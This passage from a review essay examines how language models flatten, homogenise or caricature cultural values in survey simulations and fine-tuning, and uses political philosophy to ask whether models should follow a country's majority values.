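Here $k$ is the size of the model's differences relative to the real ones, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. GPT-5 had a $k$ of 0.49 and an $r$ of 0.27, which gives an error of about 0.98, barely better than assuming no differences. Scaling its differences up to full size ($k = 1$) would raise the error to 1.46. The error is lowest when $k$ equals $r$, so GPT-5's differences, though smaller than the real ones, were still too large given how weakly they correlated with them. Larger differences would help only if a model had better information about the societies.

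An earlier study found flattening in predictions of life satisfaction, which varies by country but isn't itself a value. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the profiles of 64,000 World Values Survey respondents from 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life. In respondents' own answers, country effects ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, after adjusting for individual circumstances such as income and health. In the models' predictions, most were within half a point of the American level, and in Llama's within 0.2, even though every profile named the country.

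The models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression, though the regression had the advantage of being fitted to answers from the same survey. Pataranutaporn and colleagues then told Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa. Its predictions for four African countries improved, but part of the error remained, and this information also changed its predictions for Latin America.

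### How the same prompt can flatten and caricature

Simulated surveys seem to show the opposite problem. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models answer six World Values Survey questions as people from six countries, and a personality questionnaire as people from three. For each country $c$ and question $q$, they compared the distribution of answers, $p_{c,q}$, with the average distribution across countries, $\bar{p}_q$:

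$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} D_{\text{JS}}(p_{c,q} \parallel \bar{p}_q)$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. $|Q|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of questions and countries. Cultural divergence preservation is the models' result divided by the human result. Chae and colleagues call a value below 100 per cent "flattening" and a value above it "caricature".

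When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, differences between countries in the models' answers were 184 to 501 per cent of the human level. With long personas covering occupation, religion, personality and habits, they were 14 to 59 per cent. Short character sketches came closest to the human level, at 44 to 99 per cent. However, the long personas drew their details from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans were equally likely to be religious, which would reduce country differences regardless of the model.

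The high scores for country prompts seem to conflict with Abels and colleagues' finding that answers to such prompts fell short of the target country's position on the cultural map. They also found that these answers varied far less than people's, which can explain the conflict. In the invented example, the model that only homogenises has the right gap between the countries' averages. But it always answers 4 for country A and 3 for country B, so the two distributions don't overlap, and it scores 333 per cent. The model that answers 5 and 2 gets the same score, although its gap is three times too large, because the divergence ignores how far apart two answers are on the scale. Some or all of the caricature that Chae and colleagues measured may therefore be homogenisation. Homogenisation still misrepresents people, but a developer would correct it by restoring disagreement within countries,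 not by moving their averages closer together.

Their most useful result is that the usual measures of accuracy, which compare each simulated country with the real one, barely detect the loss of country differences. The researchers replaced each country's real World Values Survey distribution with the average of all six. This erased all country differences, but the error was only 9.3 per cent of the median error of the models they tested. A developer who relies on such a measure could therefore select a model that has lost every cultural difference and barely notice. The long personas flattened the differences most, yet they had the lowest error in six of eight comparisons.

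### What cultural fine-tuning changes

These models responded to prompts without further training on cultural data. Training on people's real answers could be expected to do better. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Flattened* with six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models, with supervision, on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then had them answer 31 questions as 80 other people from each country. The prompts gave each person's country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status.

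They scored the similarity of two answers, $y_i$ and $y_j$, on an ordered scale with $k$ options as

$$S(y_i, y_j) = 1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{k-1}$$

For questions without an ordered scale, the score is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answer and that of the person it imitates. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between a model's answers for two people from different countries:

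$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - S(y_i, y_j)\,\right], \quad c_i \neq c_j$$

The researchers multiplied the alignment and diversity scores by 100. Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it reduced diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model. Diversity among people was 37.9. Models trained on the PLURAL dataset also lost country differences. The table shows each of the six models before and after training on all 14 countries.

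| Model | Diversity | Options used per question | Most common human answer chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 | 41 → 48 |
| Llama-3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 | 41 → 58 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 | 42 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 | 41 → 56 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 | 39 → 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 | 40 → 55 |
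| People | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50 |

The diversity score doesn't isolate country differences, because two people from different countries may also disagree for reasons unrelated to country. In the invented example, people score 28, and the model with no difference between countries still scores 19. But a score near zero requires nearly everyone in every country to give the same answer, so the fine-tuned models must have both flattened and homogenised.

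A model may gain alignment without learning anything new about a culture. The four people in country A answer 5, 4, 4 and 3. A model that gave the same four answers but assigned them to people at random would have an alignment score of 81 on average, while a model that answered 4 for everyone would score 88. A model can therefore score higher by leaving out disagreement that it can't attribute to the right person, so part of the trade-off between alignment and diversity comes from the scoring.

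Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models settle on the majority view, but their figures only partly support this. The models used few of the available options, yet they picked the most common human answer only 48 to 58 per cent of the time. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of people said "trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that this is a cautious choice close to many people's answers. But no answer could have earned a higher alignment score than "trust somewhat", which is the median because more than half of people chose it. Training seems to have made the models' answers uniform more reliably than it made them match the majority view.

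### Does training run out of room?

Zhang and colleagues propose that the cause is a low-rank bias. The rank of a set of internal representations is the number of independent directions in which they vary, and earlier theoretical work suggests that training favours solutions that need few directions. With only one direction, a model could order countries from less to more religious, but it couldn't separately represent that people in one of the religious countries also trust foreigners. If fine-tuning could use only a few directions, the strongest patterns in the data would occupy them and the weaker ones would disappear.

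To test this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons listed before training were still listed afterwards. In most models, there were less than half as many newly active neurons as original ones. These results are consistent with trained models using a new and smaller set of neurons for cultural questions, but the researchers say this isn't a rigorous test of cause. The number of active neurons is also a loose measure of rank, because many neurons can vary together in a single direction. And a model might use fewer neurons because it has started giving everyone the same answer.

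A simpler possible cause is that the prompts say little about each person and the researchers always took the model's most probable answer. If a model gives one answer a 55 per cent chance for everybody, this method returns that answer every time, even though the model's probabilities still contain disagreement. Sampling answers according to their probabilities would show how much of the loss this explains. One-sided training data is a less likely cause, because the researchers made sure the training answers varied.

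### Disagreement within countries

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured homogenisation directly by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers within a country by the standard deviation of real respondents' answers to the same question. The study covered 16 models, 12 countries and six World Values Survey questions. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including their religion, trust in others and position on the two axes of the cultural map.

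Much of the loss happens before anyone adds cultural data. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has only learned to continue text, had a ratio of 1.22. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions had a ratio of 0.59, although accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The base model's ratio was about the same for Western and other countries, at 1.21 and 1.22, but after instruction training the ratios were 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others. The base model's wide spread isn't necessarily realistic, since random answers would also vary a lot.

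Further training on survey answers with direct preference optimisation produced the most accurate model, which gave the respondent's exact answer 57.9 per cent of the time. Its overall ratio was 0.50, but it kept 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread in the five Western countries and only 11 per cent in Nigeria. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, with no spread at all, although that figure benefits from taking the most common answers from the test data.

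One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Respondents' actual answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. Most people would want a model to answer 1 when giving its own view, but a charity using such a model to plan a campaign against domestic violence would learn nothing about where people condone it.

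Sampling according to the model's probabilities didn't solve the problem, as it changed only 3.7 per cent of the answers. Something similar may be true of Zhang and colleagues' models, which had different training. Abels and colleagues went further and altered the probabilities themselves:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, and $r_k$ is that option's position on the scale. A $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and the researchers choose $\beta$ to keep the average answer the same. They set $T$ using other survey questions. The resulting distributions were much closer to people's. This restores a realistic amount of disagreement but adds no information about who disagrees. That may be enough for a survey researcher. For the woman whose father is ill, it would only make the model's guess about her less certain, which is an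 improvement if the guess was too confident.

### When is a best guess a stereotype?

Homogenised answers can be the best guess for each person and still give a false picture of the group. Suppose that 60 out of 100 women with the same profile would stay near their fathers. Guessing "stay" for each of them is right 60 times, and no rule that uses only the profile can do better. Yet the 100 guesses together describe a group in which nobody leaves, although 40 of the women would.

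Ziaei puts this mathematically. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is what the model knows about them, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average answer of people with the same $X$, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) \leq \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The best guesses therefore vary less than people do, unless $X$ determines the answer completely. Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses from the 60-word personas would keep about 31 per cent of the human spread. The model's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below this level, which Ziaei takes as evidence that the model ignored useful information about people there. This is plausible but not certain, because low variation can also come from aiming for exact matches. If "1" is the most likely answer for every type of Nigerian in the sample, a model with that aim should always answer 1, even if some types are more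 likely than others to disagree. The model's answers for Australians and Britons varied more than their personas could justify by Ziaei's estimate.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the sharpest accusation of stereotyping. The researchers gave seven models 55 questions and the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents. They grouped people by age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status rather than by country. For five of the models, adding the profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own by 0.03 to 0.27.

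They counted a person as homogenised if

$$\lVert m - g \rVert < \lVert h - g \rVert$$

where $m$ is the model's set of answers, $h$ is the person's own and $g$ is the centre of the person's group, made up of the median answer to each question. In other words, the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than the person's are. A randomly chosen member of the same group is closer about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check whether the real labels gave a higher rate than chance. They did for all six attributes in five of the models, whose rates ranged from 55 to 83 per cent.

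| Model | Homogenised, profile (%) | Homogenised, conversation (%) | Spread within groups (people = 1) | Differences between groups (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83 | 72 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 32 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 40 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 67 | 52 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 44 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 47 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
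| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The last two models did not pass the shuffling test for all six attributes. The two right-hand columns are for prompts with a profile.

A high rate in the first column doesn't establish stereotyping. A model that always gave the group's median answers would score nearly 100 per cent, and those answers would be excellent guesses if the person's group were the only information available. The 50 per cent baseline describes another member of the group, who isn't trying to guess anyone's answers. The shuffling test doesn't distinguish stereotyping from good guessing either, because a good guesser also uses group labels.

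The last column is better evidence. Ideal guesses may vary too little within a group, but on average they reproduce the real differences between groups, so they would score about 1. Four of the models exaggerated group differences by 40 to 77 per cent, which caution can't explain. This may be partly because the models had to choose whole options, so a small difference between groups could switch everyone's answer in one group from 3 to 4. Even so, the person receiving the answer would get an exaggerated version of their group.

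The evidence of stereotyping is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a profile made its answers less accurate and more stereotyped. Their correlation with people's own answers fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and they still exaggerated group differences by 40 per cent. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.1, because its answers were slightly more accurate with a profile and its group differences were about the right size.

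Another sign of stereotyping is ignoring what a person has said about themselves. In one condition, Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which the person mentioned the same details in passing. The rate of homogenisation fell in all seven models, from an average of 66 per cent to 44 per cent. GPT-5.1's rate was still above 80 per cent after three turns but fell to 24 per cent after five, while Qwen2.5-72B's rate hardly changed. In a check with 80 real conversations, three of four models' answers also moved away from the group centres.

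The researchers see this as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But in all five models that passed the shuffling test, the answers given after a conversation correlated less with the person's own answers than those based on a profile did. The models' answers had become less typical of the group but no closer to the individual's. Some of the change may therefore be noise, which isn't surprising when the models have to predict someone's views on religion or immigration from a conversation about investments.

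In a small further test, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 statements about the person's own values, such as being sceptical of government, along with the profile. The rate of homogenisation rose from 81 to 93 per cent, although the statements should have helped the model to tell people apart. The researchers tested only one model and call the result preliminary. If it holds up, developers can't assume that a model will treat users as individuals just because it has information about their values. They would need to check whether its advice changes when, for example, the woman says that she wants the job.

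### How far to trust the scores

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers to a questionnaire are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using 180 survey questions and five leading models from 2024 and early 2025. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same survey data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing a list of options could therefore move a model's answers further than a country typically differs from the average.

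The results of indirect tests were unstable too. The researchers had models choose between job application letters rewritten to sound more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences depended significantly on whether the prompt told them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, though these roles don't imply different cultures.

Evidence that a model matches a country on one dimension, such as China on individualism, is also little evidence that it matches on the others. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into clusters using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then repeated this with every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters agreed with the full set hardly better than chance. This was true of both the published country scores and the models' answers, so the poor agreement comes from the dimensions themselves and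 not just from the models. Agreement improved as they added dimensions, but partly because the smaller sets then contained most of the full set's data.

It is also unclear what a model's distance from Hofstede's published country scores means. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that the manual for Hofstede's questionnaire warns against comparing new scores with the published ones. The manual allows comparisons only between samples that match on everything except nationality, and a model has no age, job or schooling to match.

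Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts could make models answer like people from particular countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from each other, or 1.94 times with an optimised prompt. They conclude that steering failed. The first figure supports this conclusion, but the second is weaker evidence for it, because the human answers were country averages. If people's answers typically lie 0.3 from their country's average on the scale from 0 to 1, a real citizen would also score about 2 on this measure.

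Their last example concerns a finding that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries more than others. The original researchers had made the model choose between saving people in two countries. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so the apparent ranking of nationalities depended on forcing a choice. A cultural dilemma that offers only "stay near your father" and "take the job" could create an apparent preference in the same way.

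Khan and colleagues do not regard such tests as fundamentally invalid, and some results are more reliable than others. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different question and with a scale from 0 to 100, and found flattening in all four models each time. The test format is also unlikely to explain a large drop in diversity after training when the same questions were used before and after. Small gains in alignment, such as those on the World Values Survey after training on CARDSet, deserve much less confidence. Before treating such a gain as cultural learning, a developer should check that it remains when the order of the answers is reversed.

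## Should a model follow the majority values of a user's country?

Even if a developer solved these measurement problems and learned that a hypothetical 70 per cent of people in a country think a daughter should give up her job when her father needs care, the developer would still have to decide what a model should tell a woman who belongs to the other 30 per cent. A survey can support or refute the descriptive claim that most people in a country hold a value, but the normative claim that a model should act on that value doesn't follow from any survey result without further premises.

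### From what people value to what a model should do

For the woman whose father is ill, the full argument would run roughly like this:

1. Most people in her country say that a daughter should give up her job in such a case.
2. Their answers express what they value themselves, and they would answer the same way if they knew her circumstances.
3. Her country is the group whose values matter here, rather than her generation, her religion or her family.
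4. If most members of that group hold a value, a model should advise every member to act on it, including those who disagree.
5. No other consideration, such as harm to her or to someone else, outweighs this.

Together these premises imply that the model should advise her to give up the job. The second and third can be tested against evidence, at least in part, and there are reasons to doubt both. The fourth is a moral principle. A developer who trains a model to give everyone in a country the majority's answer relies on something like it, usually without saying so.

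One way to defend the fourth premise is to treat the majority's view as evidence of what the woman wants. If the model knows only her country, it should guess that she would prefer to stay with her father, with a probability of 70 per cent. Then she writes that she wants to keep her job. Say that 10 per cent of the women who would prefer to stay, all things considered, would write this, and 80 per cent of those who would prefer to work. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she would prefer to stay is now

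$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.23$$

In an evenly divided country, it would be 0.11. Her nationality still makes a small difference, but the best guess in both countries is that she means what she wrote. Nationality can't justify overruling people who disagree with the majority, because their disagreement is better evidence of what they value.

Knowing the majority's view may also help her predict how her relatives will react, but she can take her aunts' anger into account without concluding that they are right.

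Majorities have authority over some matters. A country needs one law on carers' leave, and a vote is a fair way to choose it, but it doesn't need a single answer to how every daughter should look after her father. A developer still needs a default for users who say nothing about their values, and that default may reach millions of people. The best arguments for basing it on national values come from political philosophers who have written about cultural recognition.

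### The case for recognising cultures

The philosopher Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people work out who they are in dialogue with others. If others ignore them or reflect back a "confining or demeaning or contemptible picture", they may come to see themselves that way, and Taylor counts this as a real injury rather than a discourtesy. He also reports the charge that supposedly neutral principles of equal treatment express the dominant culture, so only minorities have to adapt.

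A woman who thinks she should care for her father might ask a model how to arrange it and get advice on setting boundaries, as if her devotion were unhealthy. If every model she tried did this, she might start to think her values are backward.

Another Canadian philosopher, Kymlicka, argues in *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) that no state is culturally neutral. A state can do without an official religion, but it has to run its schools and courts in some language. The United States has no official language in its constitution, yet its governments drew state boundaries so that English speakers would be the majority in every state. Children must learn English at school, and immigrants under 50 must learn it to become citizens. Similarly, a model can decline to recommend a religion, but any useful answer to the woman gives some weight to her father and some to her job. The Western default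 therefore needs a justification as much as a Chinese one would.

Kymlicka and other liberals, such as Joseph Raz, argue that people choose how to live from the options their culture provides, and that they choose less freely if their culture is in decline or others look down on it.

These arguments give only limited support for following a country's majority values, because Taylor and Kymlicka were mainly concerned with groups that a larger society might overwhelm, such as French-speaking Canadians and indigenous peoples. Most people in China are not in that position at home, but they may be in a comparable one when they use models trained mostly on English text.

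Kymlicka also defines the culture that deserves support narrowly, as a shared language and shared institutions such as schools, media and law. He explicitly leaves out religious beliefs, family customs and personal lifestyles, because members of a modern society differ over them. His argument therefore supports building a model that writes excellent Chinese and knows whether a father's health insurance will cover him in another province, but not one that tells a Chinese daughter what she owes her father.

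Taylor's argument can even count against cultural defaults, because a model that assumes every Chinese woman puts her family first also gives her a confining picture of herself. He traces the ideal of being true to oneself to the German philosopher Herder, who applied it both to individuals and to whole peoples. A woman who disagrees with most of her people can't be true to both herself and them. Taylor writes that we define our identities in dialogue with the people close to us, and sometimes in struggle against what they want to see in us.

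### Cultures disagree with themselves

The political theorist Phillips (2007), in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, argues that supporters and critics of multiculturalism both exaggerate how unified cultures are. She objects most to explaining the actions of people from minority or non-Western groups by their culture while treating Westerners as individuals who make up their own minds. Her example is European governments that tried to prevent forced marriages by barring people under 18, 21 or 24 from marrying partners from overseas. In her view, these governments assumed that all Moroccan, Turkish or Bangladeshi parents are coercive and all their daughters submissive. A developer who adjusts a model for Chinese users, but sees American users as having no culture to adjust for, makes a similar distinction.

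Phillips draws on feminist critics such as the philosopher Uma Narayan, who worry about who gets to describe a culture. Practices change and people argue about them, but the more powerful members of a group can present their own version as the authentic one and use it to make others conform. Narayan calls the underlying mistake the "package picture" of cultures, in which each culture is neatly bounded and separate from the rest. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams makes the related objection that anyone who reports what a culture believes has to decide whose word to take, and that members of the culture may disagree about whose word that should be.

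A developer still can't ignore culture. Phillips thinks that culture influences and constrains people without determining what they do, much as class and gender do. She compares it to race. Showing that race is not a valid biological category doesn't end racism, and many people who reject the category still support affirmative action. Likewise, showing that "the West" is a crude label doesn't remove a model's Western lean.

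### Who bears the cost of deference?

Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, asks who gains when others defer to a group's values. Much of any culture concerns home life, including marriage, children and the care of relatives, so deference affects women and girls more than men. Okin notes that male elites around the world often answer complaints about women's rights by saying "But this is our culture". She cites Laurie Olsen's research at a California high school, where young immigrant men mostly felt free to choose between two cultures. The young women felt they had to navigate between them, which was very hard on them, because their families relied on them to maintain the original culture. Okin adds that families in many immigrant groups restrict daughters' education and choice of employment more than sons'.

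Political theorists use the term "internal minorities" for people in this position, whose own group puts them at a disadvantage. Phillips's examples include women, children, gay people and the poor.

Kymlicka would limit what groups may demand. He supports "external protections", which shield a group from the decisions of a larger society, as long as they don't let it dominate another group. He rejects "internal restrictions", which limit the basic civil or political rights of the group's own members to keep its traditions pure. Applied to models, asking a foreign company to stop its model from lecturing Chinese users about self-fulfilment would be a kind of external protection. Asking it to make the model tell reluctant daughters to obey would be closer to an internal restriction. A developer could use the same dataset of answers favouring duty to meet both requests, so it has to check how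 the trained model treats users who disagree.

Advice doesn't take away anyone's civil rights, so a strict reading of Kymlicka's rule would permit even the second request. Okin's main objection to his earlier work applies here. Families can control daughters without any law, through expectations that start in childhood, and a person's self-respect depends on her place within a culture as well as on the culture's survival. People consult models in private about such matters, and a model that repeated the family's demands would add to the pressure.

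Other liberals think it is enough if members can leave a group. Kymlicka explains in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that Chandran Kukathas asks only for a legal right to leave, while Raz also wants people to know what options exist outside the group and have the skills to pursue them. Okin thinks even Raz's version is too weak for many women, and wants the state to act against sexist practices that keep them from leaving.

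In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Bhabha objects that Okin makes Western liberalism the "measure and mentor" of other cultures and overlooks the people trying to reform them from within. He points out that liberals who regard minorities as the obedient products of tradition see them much as patriarchal elders do. The political theorist Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, objects to judging a culture mainly by how it treats women. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Halley takes the criticism of Kymlicka further, arguing that culture constrains people in many ways unrelated to women's issues.

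Bhabha and Parekh give good reasons not to rank cultures, but a model can advise the woman without ranking them. If Bhabha is right that every culture has its own dissenters, she is no less Chinese than the relatives who disagree with her.

### Would moral relativism settle it?

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by adopting moral relativism, here the view that actions are right or wrong only relative to a society's moral code. If relativism is true, nobody can criticise the 70 per cent by a universal standard, so it may seem that the model should give their answer.

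But relativism doesn't define a society's code when its members disagree. If the code is whatever most people accept, then the 30 per cent are mistaken by definition, and so is every reformer until a majority accepts the reform. That is hard to believe, and relativists needn't assume that the majority sets the code. If smaller groups have their own codes, those of the woman's province, profession and family may each require something different of her.

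The majority may also disagree with the advice that a developer derives from its survey answers. Many people who think a daughter should stay may still think the decision is hers. A survey that covers only whether she should stay can't reveal this.

Relativism also doesn't tell a developer which society's moral code to follow. An American company that always respects the customer's choice may be acting rightly by American standards but wrongly by Chinese ones. Concluding that it should follow the customs of each user's country requires a principle that applies across societies, and a strict relativist denies that any such principle exists.

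### When the daughter and the majority disagree

Suppose the woman's family wants her to resign and look after her father. She writes that she doesn't want to, and that her brother lives ten minutes from their father. Most people in her country think she should resign.

A model that followed the majority would tell her to do so, as it would any other daughter in the country, whatever she said she wanted. Taylor's argument implies instead that the model should take her family ties seriously and not treat her relatives as obstacles to a career. Kymlicka's implies that it should know about local nursing care and the law on leave. Okin would want to know why the family is asking her and not her brother, and Phillips would object to any guess about her wishes based on where she was born.

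One reply could satisfy all four philosophers. It could describe ways to keep the job while her father gets good care, suggest talking to her brother about sharing the care, and warn her that relatives may criticize her. The model could also tell her what most people in her country think, if that would help, without presenting it as the answer.

Advice that starts from what each person values also works better across the population, because it can suit all 100 people in a group where advice that follows the majority would suit only 70. It would also suit an American who wanted to leave a good job to nurse her father, even if most Americans thought that a waste.

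Letting the user's view decide is itself a value judgment, however, and some people would say that a family should make such decisions together. The model can suggest a family discussion, but it has only the user's account of her father's needs, which may be incomplete. It should therefore ask about him before helping her make plans that affect him.

A harder case is a woman who says she wants to resign because any good daughter would. Okin warns that people may accept a role because they lack power or have learned since childhood to expect little. Phillips warns against treating women from particular cultures as incapable of choosing. A model can respect both warnings by making sure she knows about alternatives, such as unpaid leave, and then helping with whatever she decides. This is close to Raz's condition that people know their options. Knowing the alternatives won't undo years of pressure,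 but a model that tried to argue her out of her values would be substituting its judgement for hers.

### Who may say what a nation values?

Users often say too little about their values for a model to base its answer on them, and some ask about the country itself. In both cases, a developer still needs someone to describe the nation's values, whether the government, a survey majority, native annotators or users themselves.

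China's government has tried to do this directly. A 2023 rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China requires Chinese models to embody socialist values, and the government also promotes the list of core socialist values behind Wu and colleagues' corpus. Haslett, Huang and colleagues tested whether Chinese models' answers resemble those of Chinese people in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (December 2025). They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires. One has 36 statements on six moral themes, such as care, loyalty and authority. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable.

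The researchers standardised each set of answers so that only the relative ratings counted, which makes their similarity score in effect a correlation. They compared the models with individual Chinese and American respondents, and all 20 models were closer to the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. This comparison covers 15 models because several refused some of the questions.

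Haslett and colleagues say that prompting in Chinese or telling a model that it is Chinese only slightly reduced its lean towards American respondents, but their coefficients suggest a somewhat larger effect. Switching from an English prompt with an American persona to a Chinese prompt with a Chinese persona would narrow the gap by about 0.16, because the answers move both towards Chinese respondents and away from American ones. The models still remained closer to the Americans.

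The researchers conclude that American values persist despite Beijing's directive. But the study measures agreement with Chinese respondents, not compliance with the government. The questions that contributed most to the lean toward American values were about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to, none of which is on the official list. The researchers left out questions on political regimes, where official direction probably matters most, because Chinese respondents' answers weren't available. Removing the statements about loyalty and authority, which come closest to official values such as patriotism, made the lean larger, so those statements didn't cause it. A Chinese company could therefore follow the directive closely and still produce a model with these results.

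Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes. They point to the dominance of English training text, and suggest that some Chinese companies may have trained on the output of American models and that training models to be harmless leads them to rate care highly, as Americans did. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so later ones may differ.

A survey majority is a better guide than a government to what people think, but the same study shows that it can still represent them poorly. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This is probably because the Chinese respondents' answers followed a common pattern less closely, so any fixed set of answers fitted them worse. That may explain part of the models' lean toward Americans, but not all of it, because every model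 had a larger gap in similarity than the Chinese average did.

Native annotators can explain what a survey question leaves out, such as how people would phrase a refusal to an uncle. But a developer who recruits a few of them also chooses which of the country's people get to describe it. Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, argues that anyone deciding what a group is entitled to should consult its women and not only its elders or its men. The same reasoning applies to a panel of annotators who decide what daughters owe their families. PLURAL includes contested values in its data, which at least leaves room for such disagreement.

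Users are the best judges of their own values, but they have no special authority on what their nation values. The woman may be wrong about how many of her compatriots agree with her, so if she asks, the model should give her survey figures instead of repeating her opinion. If she asks about leave, it should tell her what the law says, whatever she or the majority thinks of it.

Her authority is also limited when someone else bears the consequences. Haslett and colleagues' Chinese respondents rated corporal punishment as relatively more justifiable than the Americans did. Suppose a father in a country where most people approve of beating children asks a model how hard to hit his son. He agrees with the majority, so neither his values nor theirs would give the model a reason to refuse. The reason to refuse is that the boy would bear the consequences. He also belongs to that culture, but his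 father has not asked him and the survey did not include him.

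## How can alignment data represent cultures without caricature?

For a model to treat the woman with the sick father as a person and still know something about China, its training data would need to include Chinese daughters who stay, daughters who leave, and daughters who keep their jobs and arrange care. How the model's replies should reflect these choices depends on the developer's aim. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible aims for pluralistic alignment, the effort to build models that serve people with differing values.

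The first is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model with this aim gives every reasonable answer, meaning any with some evidence behind it or that a large part of the population would accept. It might tell the woman about staying, leaving and sharing the care with relatives. This guards against homogenisation, because the model doesn't present one view as everybody's. But the model could give the same list in Chengdu and Chicago, which would be flattening. It might also give a view held by 2 per cent of people as much space as one held by 60 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though models at the time were poor at this.

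A steerable model gives answers that faithfully reflect a chosen attribute, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value. Steering by country prevents flattening, since the developer can ask for a Chinese answer and get one that differs from the American answer. It also allows caricature, because one Chinese answer has to represent 1.4 billion people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as steering. The two steer by different attributes. "Chinese" is much broader than "wants to keep her job and is worried about her father", and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping.

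Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 per cent of the woman's compatriots say a daughter should stay, the model gives that answer 70 per cent of the time. Over many replies this prevents both flattening and homogenisation, so it is a good aim for simulating a survey. But the answer any one person receives is random. If the model ignored what users wrote, its advice would match a woman's own view 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it always gave the majority answer. The model would also repeat harmful views as often as people hold them.

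A sensible way for a model to give advice is to offer a range of answers until the user says what matters to her, and then tailor its advice to that. Earlier systems produced the range by combining a main model with several models that represented different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce it. With either method, the developer needs data that show how people in the same country disagree.

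### From survey answers to preference pairs

For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from individual people's survey answers instead of country averages. The answers came from the 2017–2022 round of the merged European and World Values Surveys, which had 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The researchers kept 41 of 59 groups of related questions, choosing those about how people ought to behave or what they should strive for. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. Two researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on only 79.7 per cent of them, so the line between values and other beliefs is blurred. They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

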